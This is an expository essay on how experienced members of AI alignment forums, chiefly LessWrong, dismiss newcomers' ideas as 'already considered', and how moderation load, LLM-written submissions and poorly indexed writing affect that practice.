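# "Already considered" dismissals in AI alignment discussion and their effects on newcomers and openness

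## What is an "already considered" dismissal?

An "already considered" dismissal is a reply that rejects a proposal or an objection on the ground that somebody dealt with it long ago, without stating the argument that did so. Newcomers may get this reply when they raise a familiar idea in discussions of AI alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend them to pursue. Much of that discussion happens on public internet forums, above all LessWrong, which dates from 2009. People on the forums disagree about whether such replies are a sensible way to save time or a way of keeping outsiders out. The evidence about their effects in alignment discussion is mostly testimony from newcomers and moderators, and the measurements come from other online communities.

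Here is an invented exchange. A newcomer to LessWrong posts a plan for using a very capable AI safely. Nobody ever talks to the system. People hand it a mathematical statement, it returns a proof, and a small checking program, short enough for a person to read line by line, reports only whether the proof holds. A regular answers: "People considered boxing years ago. It doesn't work." ("Boxing" is forum shorthand for confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel.)

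The regular has made three claims in eight words: that somebody discussed boxing, that the discussion went against it, and that the conclusion applies to this version, with its proof checker, as well as to a machine that chats with its keepers. The newcomer can't check any of these claims from the reply alone. Other replies to the same post would let the newcomer check more, and it helps to put five of them on a scale.

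1. Bare assertion, which is the reply above. The newcomer has nothing to examine except the regular's standing on the site.
2. Referral to a whole body of writing: "Read the Sequences." The text is public, so the newcomer can in principle find the answer. But failing to find it proves nothing, since it may sit in an essay they skipped, or one they read without seeing that it applied.
3. Naming the objection: "Boxing fails because a clever enough system will manipulate whoever reads its output." The newcomer can hold this up against the plan at once (and may think it weak here, since the reader sees only "valid" or "invalid"). They can also search for it. They still don't know who argued it, from what assumptions, or what anyone said back.
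4. Linking the passage: the same sentence, with a link to the paragraphs where somebody makes the argument. Now the newcomer can see the date, the assumptions and the comments underneath, and can find out whether the author had a proof checker in mind or a talking machine.
5. Answering the proposal directly: "Your checker stops the system talking its way out, but a machine that only proves theorems won't stop anyone else from building one that does more." The newcomer can check the reasoning itself and needs no history at all.

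A bare assertion is a fully unsourced dismissal because it names no argument, author or page. A referral to a whole body of writing is also an "already considered" dismissal because it leaves the argument unstated. A reply that names the objection usually isn't one, but it can be if the label is opaque. For example, "that's just Goodhart" conveys an argument only to someone who already knows that "Goodhart" refers to measures that stop working once people optimise for them. A sourced reply names the objection and links to the place where someone argues it. A link alone can be insufficient if it leads to a very long essay with no hint of where to look.

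The definition applies whether or not the regular is right. Boxing may well be hopeless, even with a proof checker, but a correct dismissal and a mistaken one look the same to the person being dismissed. The scale doesn't measure courtesy either, since a bare assertion can be warm and friendly and a detailed critique can be thoroughly unpleasant.

### The forums, the Sequences and the votes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started LessWrong as a community blog about human rationality, or ways of thinking that help people form true beliefs and achieve their goals. Yudkowsky also introduced AI as a topic, and it has remained one. Activity had dwindled by 2015. A full-time team relaunched the site in 2017 and still runs it, under the name Lightcone Infrastructure.

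The Sequences are the essays by Yudkowsky that provided the site's initial content. He began them in 2006 on an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias, posting nearly every day for several years, and an edited version later appeared as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The several hundred essays cover belief and evidence, bias, language, evolution, physics and ethics, and AI recurs throughout. In the site's FAQ, the LessWrong team lists them among the core readings, which it calls "commonly assumed background knowledge", though it acknowledges that not everybody agrees with the ideas. So a regular who says "read the Sequences" is appealing to a shared expectation that the team has put in writing.

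The Alignment Forum is a narrower venue than LessWrong, meant for AI safety researchers, and only invited members can post there directly. The same team runs both sites, which share user accounts. Every Alignment Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, with a symbol beside its title and a separate vote count, so a newcomer can come across a researcher's technical post without visiting the Alignment Forum.

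Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. A user's karma is the sum over everything they have written, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. By default, the front page ranks posts by a mix of karma and recency, and shows only those that moderators have classed as "Frontpage", meaning broadly relevant to the site, not tied to the news, and written to explain rather than persuade. Readers can tick a box to see the rest. Moderators review each new user's first post or comment and may reject it. The software limits how often heavily downvoted users can post.

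A newcomer can therefore be rejected without a word, which is below even bare assertion on the scale. In the FAQ, the LessWrong team tells new users who are quickly downvoted that they are "probably violating a norm or ignoring expected knowledge on the site", that this doesn't make them unwelcome, and that they should read up a bit more before trying again. The advice is kindly worded, but it is written in advance for everyone and refers them to a whole body of writing, so it doesn't help a downvoted person work out whether they broke a norm or missed a text, or which text.

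An early LessWrong essay, *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, urged members to trust their own judgment and downvote comments that seemed poor, arguing that online communities die when their members hold back for too long. The FAQ also describes moderators as guarding a "well-kept garden". But the team's commenting guidelines ask people to present their own perspective rather than state the group's consensus or invoke authorities, and to get curious about what the other person is thinking. "People considered this years ago" is a statement of group consensus, so a regular who took the guidelines literally would not write it. The site also introduced a separate agree/disagree vote on comments, which was still something of an experiment in July 2022. Readers can now express disagreement with a comment without lowering its karma.

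### An exchange from 2026

*Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (Habryka, 2026), a LessWrong essay by Oliver Habryka, who heads the site's team, argues that people who gather power for a good cause should first ask whether they can protect it from corruption. LessWrong was among the things Habryka was unsure he could protect. One commenter replied at length that the site didn't need a succession plan, and added in brackets that the Sequences were "probably not-required-reading", because many current members pick up the norms without having read them.

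In reply to this aside, another user wrote that anyone who thought the Sequences were about instilling norms would "definitely need to read the original source material, which explicitly denies this!" The user argued that people make and unmake norms, whereas the structure of reality determines which ways of thinking produce accurate beliefs.

The commenter replied that nearly all large-scale human communication instils norms, then added, "feeling incredibly insulted. I've read the Sequences". They had also listed not insulting people about their knowledge of source material as one of the site's norms. The other user called that a "catastrophically bad norm", because knowledge of a text spreads by correcting people who misdescribe it, and a correction always risks giving offence. Soon afterwards the commenter said they were opting out. Asked, with what reads as real curiosity, why they thought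 argument was bad for the site, they replied that alienated people might stop posting. They also conceded that they had noticed they were getting defensive, and that the same comments might have worked well on somebody else.

This is a mixed case. The reply contained an argument, so it was not an unsourced dismissal, but it also referred the commenter to a whole body of writing, asserting that the Sequences "explicitly" deny something without saying where. A link would have been especially useful to this commenter, who had read the essays and could have checked the passage and said whether they had forgotten it or read it differently. In fairness to the user who replied, the dispute was about what a text says, which reading the text can settle.

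The commenter was stung by the inference from "you disagree with me about this" to "you haven't read it", which was false in this case. It is unclear how far the episode applies to alignment newcomers, because the discussion was about LessWrong and its culture rather than an alignment idea, and the commenter described themselves as someone who spends a lot of time on the site. This is also one person's account of one incident. The episode does show that a reply can give a reason and still read as an accusation of ignorance.

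### Advice to read, and the courtier's reply

Many people who say "read the Sequences" are sincerely recommending the essays. One post that does so appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to use evidence to do the most good). Its author had noticed that people who joined through university groups tended to write off LessWrong's material as weird or unimportant, and thought this was a mistake. The post describes what the author got from each part of the Sequences, including one on beliefs that make no predictions, one on noticing one's own confusion, and one on letting go of a belief, which the author had read while doubting their religion. It also mentions a shorter selection of fifty essays. When a critic preferred the original books behind Yudkowsky's ideas, the author replied that they had named the specific ideas so that readers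 who already knew them could skip the essays.

Such a post differs in practice from a dismissal because its reader has not made an argument that the advice is meant to dispose of, and gets enough detail to judge whether the reading is worth it. The two can still be hard to tell apart. In the comments under the post, one person defended the Sequences as the best large thing to read for someone starting work on alignment. Another saw nothing about AI risk in the list of titles and asked where the core pieces were. The defender replied that references to AI risk appeared throughout, then listed some essays and warned that the list was far from complete. The question turned a referral into a set of links within one reply, but this required one person willing to ask and another willing to look for the essays.

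Pointing someone to existing writing can also help them more than answering on the spot. In an older LessWrong thread about the phrase, one user recalled asking a simple question about personal identity in the site's chat channel and being directed to a particular sequence. It was more useful than rebuilding the whole argument in chat would have been, though it did not persuade the user.

Others in that thread used a harsher name, the "courtier's reply". P. Z. Myers, a biologist who blogs as Pharyngula, coined it during the dispute over *The God Delusion*, Richard Dawkins's 2006 book against religion. In Myers's parody, a courtier defends the naked emperor by complaining that Dawkins has not read the learned discourses on the emperor's wardrobe. *Is the Emperor Naked?* (2013), a blog post about the parody, describes the pattern Myers was mocking, in which a critic of religion argues against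 one conception of God and a defender replies that the argument would fail against a more sophisticated one.

In one real instance of the dispute, the biologist H. Allen Orr, reviewing Dawkins in the *New York Review of Books*, complained that Dawkins had not engaged with religious thought and its "meticulous reasoning". Dennett (2007), in *Open Letter to H. Allen Orr*, asked which highbrow thinkers Orr had in mind. When he got no satisfactory answer, Dennett pointed out that he had now asked twice. On the five-step scale, Orr had referred him to a whole body of writing, and Dennett was asking for names.

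An "already considered" dismissal overlaps with a courtier's reply, which rejects critics for not having read enough. The difference is that an "already considered" dismissal rejects an idea because somebody has supposedly settled it. Someone can give one without mentioning reading, as the regular does in the invented exchange.

Myers's joke works only because the emperor is naked, which makes scholarship about the cut and colour of his clothes irrelevant. *The Courtier's Reply* (2011), a blog post on the dispute over religion, argues that the charge therefore holds only if the unread material is irrelevant, so one has to check which parts of it bear on the argument actually made. A LessWrong user in the older thread similarly said that the problem was literature that only works out the consequences of the disputed claim, not the amount of literature. Old writing on boxing may bear directly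 on a new boxing proposal. But if a newcomer doubted that capable systems would have goals at all, and a regular sent them to essays about which goals to give such a system, that would be a courtier's reply in Myers's sense.

*Who Gets to Give the Courtier's Reply?* (2012) quotes Yvain (the pen name of Scott Alexander, an early and prolific LessWrong contributor) on a problem with refusing to read: any excuse strong enough to spare him from books about reptilian British monarchs would also spare people from reading critics who are right. His provisional rule was to read in areas where he disagreed with many people he otherwise considered smart and rational. The post adds another group worth taking seriously, people whose picture of the world differs from one's own but whose predictions are much the same.

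Yvain's rule gives newcomers who respect the regulars on LessWrong a reason to read when the regulars say an idea is old, but it doesn't help them choose which of several hundred essays to open.

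## Why do experienced participants answer newcomers this way?

Regulars answer briefly partly because they have seen the proposal before, often many times. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, described this experience in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). He was discussing some people's view that funders should back almost anyone who wants to try alignment research, as venture capitalists back many start-ups in the hope that a few succeed. That approach works only if the bets differ enough that they don't all fail for the same reason. Wentworth thought they were too similar, because most newcomers begin with the same few "Bad Ideas".

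Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. The assistant AI might interpret another system's internals, find flaws in another system's plan, or help to design an aligned system. People who know fewer of the standard arguments propose training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems until they stop appearing. Those who prefer theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. Wentworth's first idea was a variant of this. He thought most people needed about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work.

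He labelled all this "highly subjective and tentative", and the 75% is a guess. But if it is roughly right, a regular who has talked to forty newcomers from machine learning has heard much the same proposal about thirty times. By then the regular can probably predict the follow-up questions too, and it's easy to see why they would reply with a sentence instead of a page of explanation.

A common idea isn't necessarily a bad one, though. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, quoted the 75% guess in the comments and replied that he didn't think these were "crazy or bad ideas at all". He complained that each was an entire research topic and not yet a plan for solving alignment. So two experienced people could recognise the same proposal instantly and give the newcomer quite different verdicts. When another commenter asked Wentworth why he considered the ideas bad, a member of the LessWrong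 team linked to a series of essays in which Wentworth discusses a few of them, and described the essays as somewhat rough.

Wentworth also gave a reason for dismissing ideas that doesn't depend on having heard them before. He argued that alignment is a young field in which nobody can prove that an approach will fail, so when one looks unlikely to work, most people should "dismiss it and move on", though one or two could keep working on it so that not everyone makes the same bet. He added that much of the relevant evidence comes from similar cases elsewhere, not from formal experiments. Such evidence is harder to set out, and he thought people mistake this difficulty for uncertainty.

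Experienced researchers can have a good reason for a short answer, since they may see that a plan will fail long before they can explain how they know. But overconfident researchers sound the same, and several commenters thought the alignment community dismissed ideas too quickly. Wentworth himself had the people he taught look for the flaws in their own plans instead of dismissing their ideas. He was training about a dozen people that summer in MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, and he gave them very little direct feedback on their ideas because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him.

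### More submissions than anyone can answer

In April 2023, with AI in the news, the LessWrong team announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that many new users were joining to discuss AI and that moderation would become stricter. The team explained that LessWrong treats some questions as more settled than the rest of the internet does, so that members can work on harder ones. In a comment on the announcement, a moderator drafted replies to common kinds of AI post, including posts by people who had just heard about AI risk and thought it was absurd. The moderator called this a fairly reasonable thing to believe at first and would have been interested to hear it from the first person to raise it, but wrote that "we've had a ton of these, so you're not saying anything new". The moderator also wrote that people whose AI posts fell short should read for about 16 hours and think for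 about four before trying again.

Another post from the team that month sketched a scale of contributions from 0 to 7. Spam was level 0, anything by a human was level 1, and earnest or passably written contributions were level 2. Contributions at level 3 didn't seem very wrong or confused, those at level 4 didn't ask 101-level questions, and those at level 5 seemed novel and interesting. Level 6 was work by aspiring researchers and other seriously engaged people, and level 7 was work by the very top researchers. A 101-level question was one a person wouldn't ask if they had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or knew the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal.

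Until then the moderators had approved everything from level 2 upwards, and had sometimes downvoted posts they approved. Now they expected to set the bar somewhere between 2.5 and 4, and to raise it if many more people came. They compared moderation to a sorting task. Moderators can't judge quality perfectly, so a stricter bar keeps out more bad contributions but also rejects more good ones. Where to set it depends on how many bad contributions are arriving.

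The team reported that in the spring of 2023 moderators rejected about nine comments a day from new users, while two or three a day met their standards.

For example, suppose those figures reflect the true quality of the comments, so that ten days bring 90 weak ones and 25 good ones. Suppose also that a moderator judges 90% of each kind correctly (an invented figure, since the team didn't measure it). Now suppose there are ten times as many weak comments and everything else stays the same.

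| Ten days of comments | Weak ones arriving | Good ones arriving | Weak ones that get through | Good ones that get through | Weak share of what readers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 90 | 25 | 9 | 22.5 | 29% |
| Ten times as many weak ones | 900 | 25 | 90 | 22.5 | 80% |
| The same, with a stricter bar | 900 | 25 | about 5 | about 13 | about 29% |

In the second row the moderator is as accurate as before, but four out of five comments that readers see are now weak. The third row shows how strict the moderator must be to restore the original mix. It assumes that the moderator's impressions of weak and good comments follow bell curves of the same width, so the only way to let in fewer weak comments is to raise the standard for everyone. A newcomer with something worthwhile to contribute then has about a one-in-two chance of being rejected, up from one in ten, although neither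 the newcomer nor the moderator has got any worse.

I find this the most persuasive part of the case for short dismissals because it explains how a community can get much harsher without any member becoming less fair or kind.

It applies less directly to replies, because a moderator has to decide about every submission, while a regular can scroll past a familiar idea in a thread.

The team was uneasy about the stricter bar and didn't feel right closing the site to 101-level questions altogether, so moderators began directing those questions to open threads for introductory AI questions. They also agreed with a commenter who wanted to distinguish people who don't know the standard arguments from people who know them and think they are wrong. The commenter considered the second group very valuable. But telling the two groups apart takes careful reading, and a flood of submissions leaves less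 time for that.

### What the replier expects to learn

Experienced participants may not think a reply is worthwhile even when they have time to write one. One AI safety researcher explained on the EA Forum that, when a post makes an argument, they ask how likely they are to learn something or change their mind by engaging with it. By this reasoning, they should reply when that chance, multiplied by the value of what they would learn, outweighs the effort of replying.

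The researcher put *p* low, though above zero, for a newcomer who thinks AI isn't dangerous and doesn't know why others disagree. The researcher already had answers to the most obvious objections and learned little from repeating them. They got much more from technical conversations with people who shared their starting assumptions. *V* could still be very large, and the researcher granted that it would be a big deal if someone convinced them that AI safety didn't matter. But they would usually make the effort only if they were reasonably sure the other person understood their reasons and disagreed anyway.

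This is hard to fault as an account of how to spend one's own time, but it leaves out what the newcomer and everyone else reading the thread would learn from a reply. It also relies on an estimate of *p* that the regular makes before reading closely. In the invented boxing exchange, a regular who stops at the word "boxing" never reaches the proof checker, the only part of the plan that might have taught them anything. A newcomer can raise *p* by showing that they know the standard answer, but first they need to find out what it is.

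### Submissions written by language models

Chatbots have since made this worse. In 2025 Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reported in *Raemon's Shortform*, a running thread of short notes, that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting accounts of some emergent process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. The writing usually looked machine-generated. A colleague's table showed closer to eight a day for the most recent month, up from less than one. Eight months later Raemon remembered the figure as 15 to 20, so the table is probably more reliable than the moderators' impressions. The full morning queue was about 30 new users. One reader spent twenty minutes asking various chatbots where to post such accounts, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

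By the time of that later note, the typical submission was harder to judge. Its author had spent months running machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT, used plausible technical vocabulary, and said they weren't an expert but had tried in good faith to check the work. The moderators disagreed about a couple of these submissions. A capable scientist from another field who was new to alignment might introduce themselves in very similar words.

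The EA Forum has the same problem. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader describes opening the list of new posts and finding 15 or 20, mostly by brand-new users. The reader wanted to give genuine newcomers a chance, but found that long, complicated posts with no upvotes were usually AI-generated. Even reading the titles was tiring.

A long post used to be a rough sign that somebody had spent hours on it and would probably read a reply. One commenter on LessWrong called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" that language models reduce or destroy. *LLM acceptable use policy*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, includes the rule that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it.

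LessWrong's rules have moved in this direction. Under *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, adopted in 2025, established users could write with AI help if they vouched for the result and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. A note on the policy bars first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. In March 2026 the team replaced the rules for established users in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Users must now put text that an AI wrote or substantially revised into a labelled block, though they may still use AI for research and light editing. Software rejects posts that score above a threshold on an automatic AI-text detector. The team extended this check to established users and announced that it would lower the threshold. It also admitted that it had enforced the earlier rule "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users".

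The team's main argument for the 2026 policy was that readers treat a sentence as testimony, that is, as evidence of what its author believes. A reader may ask why the author is so confident. If a machine wrote the sentence, the author may reread it and discover that they aren't confident at all.

One newcomer objected after studying the moderators' comments on rejected posts to learn what the site wanted. They supported the aim but distrusted the detectors, which look for predictable text. LessWrong values orderly, well-formed argument, so people who naturally write that way could be the most likely to be wrongly flagged. The newcomer reported that two commercial detectors had scored three of their papers at 55%, 60% and 70%, although no AI had written or edited any of them. They thought the site had reversed the legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to punish one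 innocent person.

Three papers and one person's word can't establish an error rate, and the newcomer hadn't tested LessWrong's detector. But the worry is consistent with the figures above. When nearly everything in the queue is machine-written, a strict threshold makes sense for the site as a whole, even though it occasionally catches a sincere person who has done nothing wrong. Established authors can clear up such doubts more easily. When a well-known researcher asked under the announcement whether posts he had dictated and then tidied with AI broke the rules, moderators looked at them and told him they were fine.

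Academic archives have taken blunter measures. In November 2025, SocArXiv, where social scientists post papers without waiting for a journal, stopped taking most new papers about AI for about three months. It still took papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and, case by case, empirical studies of AI in society. Philip Cohen, its director, said the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, encourage authors to go elsewhere, and give the archive time to write a policy. arXiv, a much larger archive, also tightened its rules that autumn and now requires proof of peer-reviewed acceptance for review articles and position papers in computer science, according to Singh (2025).

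During the pause, SocArXiv could reject a sound paper because of its topic. The later *AI Policy* (2026) is more specific. It lists warning signs, including grand theories with "fanciful equations" and papers chopped into many short sections, and links to an appeal form. One of its stated purposes is to give independent researchers clearer signals about why their work falls short. The archive's volunteers are under much the same pressure as forum moderators, but they still chose to write down their reasons. Their task is easier in one respect, because they can decline to host a paper without claiming that somebody has already refuted it.

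### Which reasons would excuse a missing link?

Having to repeat an answer is a good reason to keep the reply short, but it is also a reason to include a link. If a full answer takes two hours to write and a link takes a minute to paste, answering thirty newcomers takes five minutes each, and they all get the full answer. Raemon similarly wished that somebody would write a single standard post for the people who submitted the chatbot discoveries.

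A short reply can also include a reason. One proposal in the moderator's 2023 drafts was to make an AI that doesn't do anything. The moderator called this "a very expensive rock" and gave a reason that a newcomer can argue with, which was that other people would still build AIs that do things. The moderator also noted that two experienced people had recently disagreed about another common proposal, so the matter might not be completely settled. A commenter under the same announcement suggested telling people that the community had spent hundreds or thousands of hours on their specific argument and linking to the rebuttal.

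Lack of time is a better excuse when the link is hard to find. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the team conceded that "the basics" of LessWrong "aren't well indexed and easy to reference". A regular may remember reading a convincing answer years ago but have no idea where it was. The newcomer then has to look for it without knowing the author or the right search terms. Such a reply does badly by Gwern's standard, since it takes ten seconds to write and may take an afternoon to follow up. The team's point about testimony also applies, because a regular who can no longer reconstruct the argument may find, if someone asks, that they are less sure of it than they sounded.

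Sometimes there is no link because nobody wrote the argument down, as with the hard-to-explain evidence that Wentworth described. In that case, "I've seen similar things fail" would be as short as "people considered this years ago" and more accurate. Low expected value is a reason not to reply at all, but it doesn't support the claim that somebody has settled the question.

A regular who is confident that a chatbot wrote the post, and that its supposed author won't read the answer, has little reason to look for a link to earlier discussion. This is a strong excuse when the regular is right, but a mistake leaves a sincere newcomer without that link.

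Another, less comfortable reason is that a bare "already considered" is more likely than a link to end the conversation. A newcomer who gets a link may read it and come back to explain why their version is different, and then the regular has to read that too. The LessWrong team warned in its draft guidance for rejected users that it couldn't engage in a lengthy back-and-forth, and a busy regular might feel the same.

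## How hard is it to find the argument one is told exists?

Suppose the newcomer with the proof checker believes the regular and asks where to find the old discussion of boxing. Somebody tells them to read the Sequences. Some members have made large claims about how much those essays cover. *The People of the Book* (2016), a blog post that tells the story of LessWrong partly as mock scripture, claimed that they had "successfully anticipated 9 years ago basically every challenge thrown at them since". If that is right, the newcomer only has to find the part of the Sequences that answers their plan.

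### How long the reading takes

Estimates of how much there is to read differ by a factor of about two. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* includes the moderators' draft FAQ for people whose posts they had rejected, which put the site's core readings at "over half a million words". An early version of an article on RationalWiki, a wiki that criticises pseudoscience and is often rude about LessWrong, estimated that the four "core" sequences linked to more than 150 posts of 2,000 to 3,000 words each, and that all eighteen sequences came to around a million words, with a few million more in the comments. People have quoted its conclusion ever since: "'You should try reading the sequences' is LessWrong for 'fuck you.'"

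A user who defended this line on LessWrong argued that it is extremely rude to tell people to read a million words of philosophy before they talk to you. The user called the million a rough estimate and asked whether anyone had counted. By 2021, RationalWiki's article, *LessWrong*, no longer included the gloss or the count and said only that the essays were longer than *The Lord of the Rings*.

The reading times below assume 250 words a minute, which is fast for philosophy. The row for the *Highlights*, a selection of fifty essays, also assumes that the essays are as long as RationalWiki's typical post.

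| Reading | Words | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| *Highlights from the Sequences* | 100,000–150,000 | 7–10 |
| Four core sequences (RationalWiki) | 300,000–450,000 | 20–30 |
| *The Lord of the Rings* (RationalWiki) | 473,000 | 32 |
| Core readings (LessWrong moderators) | over 500,000 | over 33 |
| All eighteen sequences (RationalWiki) | about 1,000,000 | 67 |

If the answer is in one essay that could be anywhere in half a million words, the newcomer will read for about 17 hours on average before reaching it. If it isn't there, they will read for 33 hours, about twice as long, and still not be sure that it's missing.

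Hardly anyone would search this way. People use the site's search box, and they can now describe their idea to a chatbot and ask where others have discussed it. Both help a good deal when the discussion is public and the newcomer can tell a real answer from a loosely related one.

*Read The Sequences*, an EA Forum post recommending the essays, pointed out that there are slightly fewer of them than days in the year and called reading them all in a year very doable. The estimates above support this, since they work out to between five and eleven minutes a day. That is a sensible pace for a long book, but a newcomer who replies to the regular twelve months later will find that the discussion is over.

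The moderator who told people with weak AI posts to read for 16 hours and think for four had a selection of material in mind but hadn't compiled it yet. At 250 words a minute, 16 hours is enough for 240,000 words, less than half of the core readings. A separate moderator comment on the announcement named some starting points, including an FAQ on superintelligence by Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, together with a response to it by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. The four hours of thinking were for finding one sub-question that the newcomer couldn't answer and making some progress on it. The moderator thought this was roughly the effort needed before anyone could judge whether AI safety was a good use of the person's time.

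An insider who knows where the answer is might take three minutes to find and paste the link. That would save the newcomer only the search, since most of the twenty hours would go on background they may need anyway. But even if only one of those hours goes on hunting for the reply to this particular plan, that is still twenty times as long as the insider would take, and every newcomer with the same idea has to repeat the search.

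### Where else the answer might be

Length would matter less if the material had a good index. The moderators have conceded that "the basics" lack one, and several people have proposed building an index of arguments. Without an index, a newcomer can read all the recommended essays and still miss the answer because it is elsewhere.

The argument may be in a comment. In 2010 Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, asked LessWrong *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). His post has 633 comments, so many that the page cuts some of them short. In one, a regular insisted that when the question had come up before, people had given evidence that smarter-than-human intelligence was possible. Asked for a link, the regular replied that they couldn't link or quote because they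 had no computer with them and their phone didn't seem to have a bracket key. After someone explained how to type brackets on a phone, the person who had asked for the link requested the quotation again, adding that it might be somewhere in the comments on that same post.

The argument may also be in an essay about something else. LessWrong users discussing RationalWiki's count noted that the sequence on quantum mechanics was probably the least read, but Yudkowsky used it to make points about personal identity and decision theory that later essays rely on. One user thought many of these points had nothing to do with physics and could have gone elsewhere. A newcomer wondering whether a copy of a person is the same person has no reason to look under quantum mechanics. Another user's favourite posts weren't on the official list of sequences.

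Unfamiliar terms also make arguments harder to find, especially for people who know the subject from another field. Philosophers call the view that free will is consistent with determinism "compatibilism", but according to RationalWiki's article, LessWrong calls it "requiredism" and calls the continuum fallacy "the fallacy of gray". The newcomer with the proof checker can search for "boxing", because the regular used that word, but may not guess that much of the relevant writing is about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions.

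Some arguments are in documents that outsiders can't open. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, asked in 2019, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* Drafts about AI safety that people shared with Dai for comment often attracted ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of those comments, including objections that somebody else is likely to raise later, never reached readers because the author disagreed with them or had no room.

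A member of the LessWrong team replied that people feel safer being wrong in private. In public they may have to answer a critic who has missed the point but looks reasonable to onlookers, on a question they have already discussed ten times. Another respondent defended the practice as a division of labour, in which chosen critics improve early drafts and the public gets polished work. These are good reasons for keeping a draft private, but privacy also means that a regular can honestly remember colleagues criticising an idea in detail and have nothing to link to. Private messages create the same problem, and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah has written about moving discussions there. One participant who preferred commenting in public had gained access to a couple of important drafts, both still unpublished, only by hearing about them by accident and asking for an invitation.

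Private arguments also go uncorrected. One researcher who gained access to a small sample of private documents on AI governance found that they all seemed to assume that a reasonable amount of spending on technical safety would produce an AI both safe and competitive, while many technical researchers were talking as if the problem were much harder. A newcomer who deferred to those documents would have accepted a disputed assumption.

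Finally, the argument may not exist in writing. In an EA Forum comment, Dai noted that various people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently looked into Paul Christiano's approach to alignment but "have not written down their criticisms". Dai was trying to compare that approach with MIRI's, which had been discussed at least ten times as much online, and worried that Christiano's looked better only because fewer people had criticised it in public. Leaving objections unwritten can therefore mislead experienced readers too, by making an idea look stronger than the people who examined it think it is.

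### Three requests for a written argument

Between 2010 and 2012, three people with more than a casual interest in the Singularity Institute publicly asked it and its supporters to set out their case properly. Kruel donated to the institute, Ben Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research there, and Holden Karnofsky assessed charities for a living.

Kruel wrote in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* that he could follow much of the reasoning on LessWrong but couldn't judge whether to believe the conclusions. The estimates seemed to him to support one another, and he asked what supported the whole, which he called a castle in the air. He also asked why well-known futurists and AI researchers weren't more alarmed.

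Yudkowsky replied at length while preparing for a conference. He answered some questions directly and named several things to read. Above all, he told Kruel about half a dozen times to read his debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everybody else behind (the "foom" debate). But he said he wouldn't hunt for links, and at least eight times he asked other users to find a link or an explanation for him. They soon supplied several.

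This was a much better answer than a bare dismissal. Kruel was delighted with one of the references, which was new to him, and wondered why people didn't mention it more. If a donor who read the site regularly had missed it, a newcomer had little chance of finding it. The debate was also hard to get through, because Hanson and Yudkowsky had conducted it in a long series of blog posts. The book that collects those posts, with a summary by the researcher Kaj Sotala, includes a report from 2013, so Kruel couldn't have had it in 2010.

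Kruel thought that an organisation asking for money to prevent a catastrophe should publish its main propositions in a list, with references, and not leave people to dig through thousands of posts and comments. He summarised the answer he kept getting as "It's somewhere in there, line 10020035, +/- a million lines". A regular retorted that Kruel just wanted a brochure and had ignored the articles people kept pointing him to. Both complaints were partly fair, because Kruel asked for evidence about some points before he had read the material on them, and the regulars pointed him to a large body of writing when he had asked for a list.

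A short version was possible. Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether his conclusions depended on a long chain of uncertain steps. He replied that the positive arguments were simple and that most of the length came from rebutting counterarguments. The case for expecting a dangerous AI, for example, was that most possible artificial minds are unfriendly, and that most intuitive methods for building a friendly one fail because the intuitions behind them are flawed. One reader called this quite helpful and said they had wanted an executive summary all along. Yudkowsky didn't start with a summary because he first wanted to know whether Kruel had read the essays and found them unconvincing or hadn't read them, since these call for different replies.

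Two months after Kruel's post, Goertzel (2010) made the same request in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can think about any subject as people do, and supporters of the institute had told him that this might kill everyone. The "Scary Idea" was that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and hadn't found a clear logical argument for this idea, so he wrote that "one basically has to construct it oneself". He asked readers to send him a link if he had missed one and promised to revise the essay if they did.

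He did so, in the full essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished. His version has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for ours.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself rapidly, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
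4. Unless its design is provably friendly, such a runaway improvement would very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the other three. For instance, he thought human values were robust, because they had already changed a lot over time. He accepted that the conclusion made sense given the premises.

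The essay is good evidence that even a well-placed expert could fail to find a statement of the argument that satisfied him, but weaker evidence that no such statement existed. Goertzel admitted to skimming, and two of the three core readings listed at the start of *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a later LessWrong series, were a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk and a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. In his long reply to Kruel, Yudkowsky had recommended the debate with Hanson instead of his own paper, which had the advantage of being a single document.

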